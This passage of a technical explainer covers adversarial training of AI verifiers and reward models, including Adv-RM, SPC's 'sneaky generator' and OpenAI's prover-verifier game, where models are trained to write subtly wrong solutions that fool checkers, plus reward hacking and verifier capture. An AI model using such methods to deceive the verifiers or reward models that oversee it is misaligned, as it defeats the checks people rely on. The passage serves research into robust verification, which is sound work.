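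Human attackers are slow, and at 26 minutes per example, they would need more than 430 hours to write 1,000. Their habits also limit what they find. The contractors mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a sentence that only implied an earlier death. The researchers used the same tool in different ways and found injuries that were more obvious but that the classifier still missed.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried to replace the contractors with a language model trained by reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for writing examples on which two classifiers disagreed, since at least one of them had to be wrong. This did not work well. The researchers wanted sentences that described an injury and that one classifier wrongly accepted, but the model often wrote harmless sentences that one wrongly rejected. Its examples were also too similar to one another.

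### Adv-RM's two reward models

Three years later, Bukharin and colleagues made this type of attacker work by changing the reward. Their method, Adv-RM, attacks reward models that score responses to general requests, so a "wrong" solution here means a poor response. Adv-RM needs a second reward model, besides the one under attack (the target), to help identify poor responses.

Let $R_1$ be the target's score and $R_2$ the second model's. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker's reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is:

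$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to an ordinary language model's responses to the same prompt. A response counts as an attack only if the target scores it above this average. The attacker's reward for such a response is larger when the target's score is higher and the second model's is lower. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for the weight $\lambda$, which makes the second model's score matter much more than the target's.

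The constant $C$ gives responses below the threshold a lower reward than those above it. The paper gives its value as −25, but the formula has this effect only if 25 is subtracted. Because $R_1$ also appears in the second line, an attacker below the threshold gets a slightly higher reward as it moves closer.

With $\lambda = 10$, $C = 25$ and a threshold of 0.2, a good response that the target overrates might have $R_1 = 3$ and $R_2 = 1$, for a reward of $3 - 10 = -7$. A poor response that fools only the target might have $R_1 = 0.8$ and $R_2 = -1$, for a reward of $0.8 + 10 = 10.8$. Training therefore favours the poor response, even though the target scores it much lower than the good one. The table adds a poor response that fools neither model and shows how the rewards change if the two models have equal weight or there is no threshold.

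| Response | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Full reward | With $\lambda = 1$ | Without the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, but overrated by the target | 3.0 | 1.0 | −7.0 | **2.0** | −7.0 |
| Poor, fools only the target | 0.8 | −1.0 | **10.8** | 1.8 | 10.8 |
| Poor, fools neither model | −0.5 | −2.5 | −25.5 | −25.5 | **24.5** |

With equal weights, the attacker earns the most for the good response, because the two models disagree about it more. Ziegler and colleagues had a similar problem. Without the threshold, the attacker earns the most for a response that the target already scores low, which is useless for retraining.

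The attacker starts as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and writes four responses to each prompt during training. The formula contains no KL penalty, so the starting model is probably the main reason the attacks remain mostly readable. Bukharin and colleagues then keep a response only if it beats the threshold and its value of $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. Training the attacker takes about 12 hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

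### How often the attacks worked

Bukharin and colleagues first tested Adv-RM with a large reward model in place of human judgment. They counted an attack as successful only if the target scored the response above average and the large model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. On the training prompts, Adv-RM succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 3% for training a generator for too long against the target and 0% for swapping words for synonyms.

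They also removed parts of the method to see how much each one contributed.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 93% |
| Filter removed | 73% |
| Unequal weights removed | 16% |
| Threshold removed | 0% |

The paper does not specify whether each row removes only one part or also the parts listed above it, so the size of each effect is uncertain. The order of the effects makes sense either way. The filter only discards failed attacks, so the attacker can still find good ones without it. The weights and threshold determine what the attacker learns to write, and a filter cannot supply attacks the attacker never wrote.

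The researchers then attacked three leading reward models. For each attack, they paired the attacker's response with another response that the target scored lower. The attack succeeded if a judge preferred the lower-scored response. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced them.

| Target | Adv-RM | Synonym swaps | Training for too long |
|---|---|---|---|
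| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 13% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 18% |

Most of these figures are uncertain by about 5 or 6 percentage points because they rely on human judgments, but the gap between Adv-RM and the baselines is far larger. The comparison with synonym swaps may still be unfair, because that attack tried at most 100 variants of each response. Tamber and colleagues, whose search could try more than 100,000, found that testing only a few variants makes models look more robust than they are.

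Language models judged the attacks less consistently than people did. DeepSeek-R1 confirmed between 71% and 99% of Adv-RM's attacks, depending on the target. Llama 405B confirmed 99% of the attacks on the Skywork model and 82% of those on the largest Nemotron model, but only 24% of those on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may have fooled the judges too.

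The reward also steers the attacker away from errors that both reward models miss. With $\lambda = 10$, a poor response that both models score at 2 earns $2 - 20 = -18$, so the attacker learns to avoid it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such errors. This gap is serious if most reward models miss the same errors, because a generator trained against the target could still exploit them.

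### Different weaknesses in different models

The attacker found a different weakness in each target. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model did not penalize nonsense in the middle of a long response, and the 340-billion-parameter one gave high scores to text without punctuation. All three were among the best models on RewardBench, which had not revealed these problems.

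Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks on one model rarely worked on another. There was some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. Attacks collected against one verifier would therefore be a poor substitute for searching for new attacks on another. The second verifier would already reject most of the collected attacks, so retraining on them would change little, and they might not include the kinds of error it misses.

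Testing a retrained verifier only on old attacks can also overestimate its robustness. Ziegler and colleagues' final classifier resisted most of the attacks that had fooled earlier versions, but contractors could still find new ones that fooled it. Most of these new attacks also fooled the earlier versions, so the weaknesses had probably been there from the start and the earlier searches had missed them.

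Old attacks are worth keeping in the training data because a verifier can otherwise stop catching them. In Juneja and colleagues' method, half of the verifier's training examples are correct steps and half are wrong steps from the current attacker and earlier versions of it. Bukharin and colleagues also kept the old attacks, but they ran a new search after each retraining and stopped after two rounds because the attacker no longer succeeded.

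## How the attacker's solutions get correct labels

Retraining on an attacker's solutions helps only if their labels are right. The verifier cannot supply these labels, because the attacker searches for solutions that the verifier misjudges. If the verifier gives a wrong solution a score of 0.95, for example, its output would label the solution correct, and training on that label would push the score slightly higher.

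The label therefore has to come from another source, and the attacker will also find that source's mistakes. The attacker earns a reward whenever the verifier accepts a solution that the labeller marked incorrect, including correct solutions that were mislabelled. A good verifier accepts nearly all of these mislabelled solutions.

Suppose an attacker writes 500 correct and 500 incorrect solutions. The labeller marks all the incorrect ones as wrong, but also 2% of the correct ones, so it is 99% accurate. An attack succeeds when the verifier accepts a solution labelled wrong. If the verifier accepts 4% of incorrect solutions and 95% of correct ones, the successful attacks consist of 20 real errors and about ten mislabelled correct solutions. A third of the new training examples then have false labels. If retraining cuts the share of incorrect solutions the verifier accepts to 1%, only five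 real errors remain and the share of false labels rises to two thirds.

False labels teach the verifier to reject correct solutions. For example, a checker that looks for "34" would reject a correct solution to Tim's streaming problem that ends with "thirty-four dollars". The attacker could learn to write answers in words and add 300 such solutions to the training set, all correct but labelled incorrect. The set might already contain 100 correct solutions with answers in words that are labelled correct. If the verifier cannot tell the two groups apart and the set is otherwise balanced, its loss is lowest when it gives all 400 a score of 0.25, so it would reject them all at a threshold of 0.5.

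### Matching a known final answer

The simplest labeller is an answer key, which Kirchner and colleagues use in their prover-verifier game. A solution that disagrees with the key is wrong, provided that the key is right and the comparison works, but either can fail. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct and had been rejected most often because of differences in language, formatting or notation. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and judged 16 of the reference answers defective.

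An answer key also misses flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes. Another solution might assume without proof that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true in that problem. An attacker rewarded only for wrong final answers earns no reward for such solutions, and the key would label any it wrote as correct.

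These flaws vary in how common and how serious they are. Mang and colleagues tested leading 2025 models on 32 questions for which a small model had found the right answer only through bad reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. Yeadon and colleagues used newer models and did not select questions this way. Of 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 contained an error, but only two of those errors undermined the argument for the answer. None of these models was trying to fool a verifier, so an attacker might produce serious flaws far more often.

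Giving a language model the answer key and asking it to check the reasoning does not solve the problem. When Yeadon and colleagues gave eight models the correct answer, the models caught 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers, but no more of the flawed solutions with right answers. When the researchers gave seven of the models a false key, those models flagged 58 percentage points more of the sound solutions, and 83% of the new flags blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. One wrong entry in a key can therefore lead a model to criticize correct steps in detail.

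### SPC and the success-rate test

SPC uses final answers to label single steps. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid judge models, which they consider biased, and human annotators, who take too long. They call their attacker the sneaky generator and their verifier the critic.

1. A language model, the solver, writes solutions to a problem with a known answer. The researchers pick a random step from a correct solution.
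2. The sneaky generator chooses one of five types of error, such as a miscalculation or a misunderstood condition, and rewrites the step to contain it.
3. The solver finishes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one.
4. The altered step counts as wrong if at least 75% of the completions from the original step reach the right answer and none from the altered step do.

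Changing the price of Tim's bundle from 20 dollars to 10 would count as wrong under this test if the solver then answered 42 dollars every time. If the solver noticed the mistake even once and answered 34, the step would not count as wrong. The test also misses errors that don't affect the answer, such as cancelling the sixes. And it could label a valid step as wrong if the solver never reached the right answer from there, because it measures whether the solver can still reach that answer rather than whether the step is true.

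Both models started as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The critic reads a partial solution, writes a short analysis of the last step and gives a verdict. It first learned from 21,800 model-written critiques of human-labelled steps from the PRM800K dataset. The researchers kept only critiques whose verdicts matched the labels. The sneaky generator also learned from PRM800K, so SPC still depends on human labels at the start.

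In the first round of the game, the critic judged a mix of correct steps and successful alterations, scoring +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Training on 6,400 critiques, half of them right, raised its accuracy on ProcessBench, a test built from human-labelled solutions, from 70.8% to 76.8%.

A second round between the updated models lowered accuracy to 72.0%. The new sneaky generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the critic overfitted to this one-sided game. They got better results by pairing the new sneaky generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. This pairing produced another 6,800 critiques, and they retrained the original critic on the data from both rounds.

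The table gives average accuracy on three tests. Each has equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, so guessing would score 50%.

| Verifier | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPC before the game | 70.8% | 71.0% | 54.9% |
| SPC after round 1 | 76.8% | 72.8% | 58.8% |
| SPC after round 2 | 77.7% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.2% | 71.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 69.7% | 73.6% | 58.5% |
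| GPT-4o | 70.1% | 68.5% | 49.9% |

SPC had the highest average on all three benchmarks, but much of the gain came from accepting more correct steps. On DeltaBench, which contains longer reasoning than the critic had trained on, the share of correct steps it accepted rose from 45.9% to 68.2% over the two rounds, while the share of wrong steps it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. On PRM800K, the critic accepted 7.0 points more of the correct steps and caught 2.7 points more of the wrong ones. Training against an attacker can make a verifier more accurate overall while it misses more errors on unfamiliar text.

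The label was also essential for training the attacker, the sneaky generator. By the end of training, 33.6% of its alterations ruined the solver's chances of success, up from 21.5% at the start. When the researchers stopped penalising it for harmless changes, the share fell to 12.1%.

### Disagreement between models

For problems without a known answer, developers can compare the verifier's judgments with those of other models, as Adv-RM does with a second reward model. But this method labels a correct solution "incorrect" if the second model wrongly rejects it, and it misses any error that both models accept.

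Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. By chance, two models that both answered wrongly would choose the same option a third of the time. The actual rate was much higher, reaching 97% for one pair of closely related models. *Pramana* (2026) puts the study's overall rate at about 60%, across more than 350 models and two sets of tests. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so choosing better models for a panel may not make the panel's errors more independent.

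Larger panels have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that judge long solutions may agree less often than models that pick from a few options.

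### Human labels

People can check reasoning without an answer key, but expert time is expensive. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists label 174 of their 237 solutions but lacked the resources to label the rest.

Experts also disagree. In a pilot study with six annotators, pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first wrong one. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong, and those labels are for ordinary model outputs. An attacker's solutions are probably harder to label, because the search tends to select errors that look like valid reasoning. People may miss these errors for the same reason that a verifier trained on human labels does.

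### Formal proof checkers

Lean checks only the formal translation of a solution, which may differ from the original. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When the researchers asked for the same argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result. A developer who used Lean's verdict as the label would have marked the faulty written proof as correct.

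Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but not every step of the written argument.

The translation of the statement can also be wrong. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), 87.2% of an AI agent's translations of university-level statements compiled in Lean, but only 57.7% also passed a check of their meaning by two language models. The check sometimes rejected faithful translations, so the true gap is probably smaller.

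A failed check can also give a solution the wrong label, because the error may be in the translation into Lean. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One plausible Lean version is false because it allows the set to be empty. No proof of that version could pass, so the check would label a correct written proof incorrect.

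### A judge that labels its own training data

All these labellers take time or money, which letting the verifier label new solutions itself would avoid. Chen and Pan (2026) tested this in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, using a model that both makes pictures and judges how well they match a prompt. They trained the generator against a frozen copy of the judge. A panel of three other scoring models, which had no influence on this training, rated the same pictures.

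At first, the judge ranked pictures much as the panel did, with a correlation of 0.76. As training went on, the correlation fell to 0.18. The pictures still looked normal, but they matched their prompts less closely. In one example, a white truck had become a van.

Chen and Pan then ran five rounds of 2,000 training steps each. Between rounds, the judge labelled the generator's current pictures, and the researchers retrained it on those labels before freezing it again. The correlation recovered a little after each refresh and then fell again. Its median peak dropped from 0.50 after the first refresh to 0.19 after the fourth.

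This experiment had no separate attacker, and Chen and Pan did not compare it with a refresh that used outside labels. But outside scores helped when they were used directly in the generator's reward. With the judge fixed after a short warm-up, the generator's score on GenEval, a separate test of whether pictures match their prompts, fell from 0.495 to 0.449. When the panel's scores replaced the judge's for one picture in 16, the GenEval score rose to 0.544.

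### DeepSeekMath-V2's extra verification

DeepSeekMath-V2 also uses its own verifier to label new proofs, but with far more computation per proof than a single verdict takes. A meta-verifier checks whether the problems the verifier reports are real. Shao and colleagues label a proof as follows.

1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of the proof, each ending in a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports a problem $m$ times. The analysis is valid if a majority of the assessments confirm it.
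3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a valid problem, the label is 1, meaning correct. The researchers discard any remaining proofs or send them to experts.

This procedure can produce better labels than the verifier's usual verdict. If one analysis has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of 64 finds it is 99.9%. Retraining on the resulting labels can teach the verifier to find flaws in one analysis that it previously needed many to find.

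The meta-verifier is needed because false alarms accumulate as well. If each analysis wrongly reports a problem in 5% of correct proofs, 64 analyses would raise at least one false alarm for 96% of them. Prompts that push a model to look for errors can have a much higher false-alarm rate, up to 37.3% of correct proofs in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026).

But extra computation does not help with a flaw that the verifier never notices. No analysis reports it, so the meta-verifier has nothing to check, and the proof gets the label "correct". Retraining on that label then makes the verifier more likely to miss similar flaws. If a fifth of flawed proofs are like this, the procedure can never catch more than 80% of flawed proofs, however many analyses it uses. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) calls this limit a blind-spot ceiling.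 It cites a study in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of the errors in their own work but caught the same errors when somebody else presented them. DeepSeekMath-V2 may be prone to this, because its generator starts each round of training as a copy of the verifier.

The system therefore avoids this circularity only in part. Mathematicians initially scored both the proofs that trained the verifier and the analyses that trained the meta-verifier, but in the last two rounds automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say that these labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they give no figures. Experts confirmed the proofs for five of the six Olympiad problems, which shows that the system worked well overall but not how many errors its labels missed.

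Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, use a reference solution for every problem. They show it to a model alongside a flawed attempt, which makes the flaw easier to find, and train a verifier to give the same feedback without the reference. In tests on hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B revised its solutions in response to feedback for up to 20 rounds. It solved 27.4% of the problems with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. Training the verifier with GPT-5.2 as a meta-verifier instead had little effect, though this did not test DeepSeek's labelling procedure. The method with reference solutions cannot label attempts at open problems, because they have no known solutions.

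## Retraining in rounds: the prover-verifier game on school mathematics

Developers can use an attacker to find errors that a verifier accepts and an answer key to label them, then retrain the verifier, attack it again and repeat. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school word problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They mainly wanted a language model to write solutions that people could check easily, but their method also produced verifiers that became harder to fool.

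### The verifier commits first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had introduced the game three years earlier. It is played by two neural networks, a verifier and a more powerful prover. The verifier answers a yes-or-no question and gets a higher reward when its answer is right. The prover sends the verifier a message about the question and gets a higher reward when the verifier answers yes, even if that is wrong. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the true answer is yes and attacks it when the true answer is no.

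Anil and colleagues showed that the outcome depends on which network settles its strategy first:

- If the prover goes first, its best strategy is to send messages that contain no information about the answer. The verifier would learn to interpret anything more revealing, so the prover does best by leaving it to guess.
- If both choose at the same time, a sound and complete verifier is a stable outcome. But so is a verifier that ignores the prover altogether.
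- If the verifier goes first, without knowing which question it will get, every stable outcome has a sound and complete verifier.

In the prover-verifier game, the verifier is fixed first, as it is when a developer freezes a verifier and then trains a generator against it. The game adds an incentive to make the verifier ready for the strongest attack that could follow.

In one experiment, the verifier had to identify the colour of a small plus sign in a 10-by-10 image. It could examine only part of the image, and the prover's message specified where to look. After training, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and attacked it, both by training the prover further and by optimising the messages directly. The verifier rejected nearly all the false claims, while another verifier, trained with a prover that always helped, accepted all of them.

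These attacks were necessary because accuracy during training can be misleading. A verifier might score well by learning the prover's "tell", a feature of its messages that happens to correlate with the right answer. Anil and colleagues note that a verifier that survives both attacks may still accept false proofs that are hard to find.

### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to written solutions. Their provers and verifiers were language models from the GPT-4 family, and the main verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. They expanded GSM8K with 100,000 problems written by ChatGPT, then trained the provers on one half of the training problems and the verifiers on the other. A program labelled each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one.

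A single prover model plays two roles, depending on its prompt. As the helpful prover, it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. As the sneaky prover, it is the attacker, and its prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer. Each round has four steps:

1. The researchers collect solutions to the verifier's half of the problems from the starting prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. Each prover contributes equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. In the first round, there is only the starting prover.
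2. They train a verifier on this collection, beginning from the same starting weights every time.
3. They freeze the verifier and train a prover against it on the other half of the problems, again from the original weights. The prover gets each role half the time.
4. They add the new prover's solutions to the collection for the next round.

In the main experiment, the third step ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.

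The new solutions replace some of the old ones, so the number of solutions per problem stays the same. The amount of verifier training is also constant, and no weights carry over between rounds. A fifth-round verifier therefore differs from a first-round one only in the mixture of solutions it was trained on. If it is harder to fool, the cause cannot be extra data or longer training. The attacks may not be the only cause, though, because the mixture also gains solutions from the helpful provers.

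Chen and colleagues settled on a similar arrangement for SPC when they retrained the original critic on the data from both rounds.

### How the two models learn

The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem. Its loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}(V) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(c\,[V(x,y_1) - V(x,y_2)]\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x,y)^2\big]$$

Here $V(x,y)$ is the verifier's score for solution $y$ to problem $x$, which can be any number, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The sign $c$ is +1 if only $y_1$ is correct, −1 if only $y_2$ is correct, and 0 if both are correct or both are wrong. The published formula lacks the minus sign in front of the logarithm, so minimising it as printed would train the verifier to score wrong solutions above correct ones.

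A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the correct solution scores 2 points above the wrong one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points below. The first term depends only on this difference, so the verifier could add the same number to every score for a problem without changing it. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, prevents this by keeping scores close to zero. In preliminary tests, Kirchner and colleagues found that ordinary cross-entropy worked about as well.

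For the prover, they first subtract the average score of a batch of solutions written for the same problem in the same role. With $V'$ as the result, the reward is:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} a\,V'(x,y) & \text{if } V'(x,y) > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In this signed reward, the sign $a$ is +1 if the solution fits the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and −1 otherwise. A small KL penalty keeps the prover near its starting point. The team also tried a gated reward, which is the verifier's raw score if the solution fits the role and −2 otherwise.

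The table shows both rewards for an invented batch of four solutions by the sneaky prover, whose average score is 1.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Signed reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Wrong and convincing | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Correct and unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −2 |

A convincing wrong solution earns the most under both rewards. But under the gated reward, even an unconvincing wrong solution earns more than a correct one, so the sneaky prover can improve quickly just by getting the answer wrong. Under the signed reward, an unconvincing wrong solution earns no more than an unconvincing correct one. The prover therefore has more incentive to write something the verifier will accept, and the signed reward worked better in practice.

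### How the attacks change the training data

The attacks help the verifier by making a rare error common. Suppose that ignored conditions make up 0.1% of the incorrect solutions in the first collection, as in the earlier example with four kinds of error. A sneaky prover discovers that the verifier accepts them and learns to write nothing else. If its solutions then replace a quarter of the incorrect ones, the share of ignored conditions becomes:

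$$0.75 \times 0.1\% + 0.25 \times 100\% \approx 25.1\%$$

Among 100,000 incorrect solutions, the number that ignore a condition rises from 100 to 25,075.

The error's contribution to the verifier's loss grows by the same factor. If the verifier gives a solution with this error a score of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, the cross-entropy penalty is 3.0. Averaged over all the incorrect solutions, this adds 0.003 to the loss in the first collection and 0.75 in the second. The verifier must therefore learn to reject the error to reach a low loss on the second collection, which was not necessary on the first.

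The common errors remain well represented. Arithmetic slips, for example, still make up 45% of the incorrect solutions, down from 60%. But a rare error that the sneaky prover did not produce also loses a quarter of its examples, going from perhaps 100 to 75, so training does slightly less to teach the verifier to catch it.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the project, reports that the old exploit no longer convinces the retrained verifier, so the next sneaky prover has to find a different one. Old attacks must stay in the collection because each new verifier starts from the original weights and keeps nothing it learned in earlier rounds. If the starting prover and four later ones contributed equally, each would supply a fifth of the solutions, and the first attacker's most common error would still be far more frequent than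 it was at the beginning.

### What the theorem guarantees

Kirchner and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, an equilibrium of the game has a perfect verifier. They treat the game as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and the other players respond as well as they can. The verifier leads, choosing its strategy with the two provers' responses in mind. An equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can do better by changing its strategy under these rules.

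The theorem makes two assumptions about the provers' rewards. A solution that fits the prover's role must always earn more than one that does not, and among solutions that fit, a higher score must earn more. Every problem must also have at least one correct and one incorrect solution. The theorem then states that the game is at an equilibrium with the verifier leading if and only if two conditions hold:

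- **Completeness:** the helpful prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier gives each of these solutions a score of 1.
- **Soundness:** the verifier gives every incorrect solution a score of 0.

One direction of the proof is short. If both conditions hold, neither the provers nor the verifier can gain by changing strategy. The helpful prover already earns the highest possible reward. The sneaky prover scores 0 for any wrong solution and would score even less for a correct one. The verifier makes no mistakes, so its loss is zero.

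For the other direction, suppose the game is at an equilibrium. The verifier could judge every solution correctly, which gives zero loss whatever the provers do, so its loss at the equilibrium must be zero. If the helpful prover gave a wrong answer to some problem, it could get a higher reward by switching to a correct one. If it gave a correct answer that scored below 1, the verifier's loss would not be zero. The equilibrium must therefore be complete.

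Now suppose that the verifier gives some wrong solution a score above 0. If the sneaky prover's current solution to that problem is wrong, that solution must score 0, because the verifier has zero loss on what the provers write. The sneaky prover would then earn more by switching to the wrong solution that scores above 0. If its current solution is correct, it would earn more by switching to any wrong one. Either way, it could do better, which contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium. The equilibrium is therefore also sound.

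This last step works only if the sneaky prover can write the solution that the verifier wrongly accepts. The theorem guarantees this by letting the provers use any rule that assigns a solution to each problem. Suppose instead that the sneaky prover could make only arithmetic slips. A verifier that caught every slip but accepted Tim's solution with the wrong bundle price would have zero loss, and the game would be at an equilibrium, because the sneaky prover could not write that solution.

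A real language model cannot produce every possible solution with reasonable probability, and training may fail to find the errors it could produce. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and aim for a weaker form of soundness, in which the verifier is not fooled by provers of the same kind as the helpful one. That may be enough if the verifier will only judge such a model, but the verifier may be less reliable when judging a stronger model or one that makes different kinds of mistakes.

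The training rewards also depart from the theorem. The signed reward violates the first assumption, because an unconvincing wrong solution earns −1 while a correct one that scores half a point above average earns −0.5. The gated reward follows the assumptions more closely but worked worse.

The theorem is also limited to verifiers that make no mistakes. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, argue that results of this type are much weaker once the verifier may make occasional errors, as any real one does. They propose a version of the game in which the verifier minimises its worst error on any input instead of its average error, so a rare failure counts as much as a common one. This version also allows several exchanges of messages, and they prove that its approximate equilibria match verifiers with limited error rates. But minimising the worst error over all possible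 inputs is much harder than minimising an average over a training set, and their experiments do not use the more advanced methods they suggest for it.

### How long it took to fool the verifiers

In the main experiment, the sneaky prover needed more training steps in each successive round before its wrong solutions scored as well as the helpful prover's correct ones. This could have been a side effect of using one model for both roles, since learning to be helpful might slow down learning to be sneaky. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers that played only the sneaky role or simply sought high scores. They attacked verifiers from five rounds with three different rewards:

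- With the signed reward, they tested whether the result depended on the shared model.
- With the gated reward, they tested whether the verifiers could also resist a kind of attacker that they had not trained against.
- With the verifier's score as the whole reward, they tested the verifiers against ordinary reward hacking.

The first two attacks succeeded when 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored on average as high as the helpful prover's correct solutions from the same round. The third succeeded when the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%.

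All three attacks generally took longer against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers from after the first round. When it had a thousandth, attackers using the signed reward or the score alone could still find exploits until the last of the five rounds. The improvement therefore extended to attackers and rewards that the verifiers had not faced in training, but all these attackers were versions of the same prover.

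The number of steps measures how much work an attack takes, not how many errors the verifier accepts. A verifier that takes twice as long to fool may have half as many blind spots, or the same number but harder to find. The standard for success also changes between rounds, because the attacker has to match the scores of that round's helpful prover. If the helpful prover's solutions become more convincing, the attacker has to score higher.

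For the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, Kirchner and colleagues chose how much each earlier round contributed to the training mixture by checking whether robustness increased from round to round. The increase they report at that size is therefore partly a result of this selection. They used the same mixture for the other sizes without retuning it, so the results for the larger verifiers are better evidence.

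The researchers also measured how well the verifiers could choose among ordinary solutions. They gave each verifier $n/2$ correct and $n/2$ incorrect solutions to the same problem, so a random choice would be right half the time. To collect enough of both, they sampled up to 2,560 solutions per problem. Normal best-of-*n* accuracy would have been a poor test because later helpful provers solved more problems, which gave their verifiers an easier choice.

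Verifiers from later rounds chose a correct solution more often. However, each verifier judged solutions from its own round's helpful prover. Those provers had learned to write solutions that a small verifier could check, so some of the improvement may come from clearer solutions rather than better verifiers.

### From obvious mistakes to subtle ones

The sneaky prover's errors also changed. In one problem from the first round, John takes three exams in three hours. The first lasts 45 minutes and the second is twice as long. The sneaky prover made three arithmetic errors. It added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33.

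In a problem from the fourth round, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet equally, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. Dividing 1,150 by 400 gives 2.875, so they need three gallons and pay $75 each. The sneaky prover wrote 3.25 instead, rounded up to four gallons and concluded that each should pay $100. Everything after the division follows correctly. Another solution from the same round includes the claim that November has 11 days, so the later errors were not always subtle.

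To measure the change, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions. Across the rounds, the average rating rose, but the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. This fits the examples, because a solution with one bad step has a low minimum but a high average. The low minimums also mean that GPT-4 could usually still find the flaw, even when the smaller verifier missed it.

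Human evidence for the change is weak. In a pilot study, ten contractors had one minute to judge each solution, and their accuracy on the sneaky prover's work fell from round to round. But they judged the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could explain the fall, although practice would have made them more accurate.

A later study had a better design but did not include the sneaky prover. The researchers randomly assigned solutions to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. Excluding four contractors who did no better than guessing left 15,983 judgments. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. When the researchers instead trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became so hard to follow that contractors made nearly twice as many errors on them as on solutions from a less heavily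 trained prover, according to OpenAI.

### When the verifier learns to recognise the attacker

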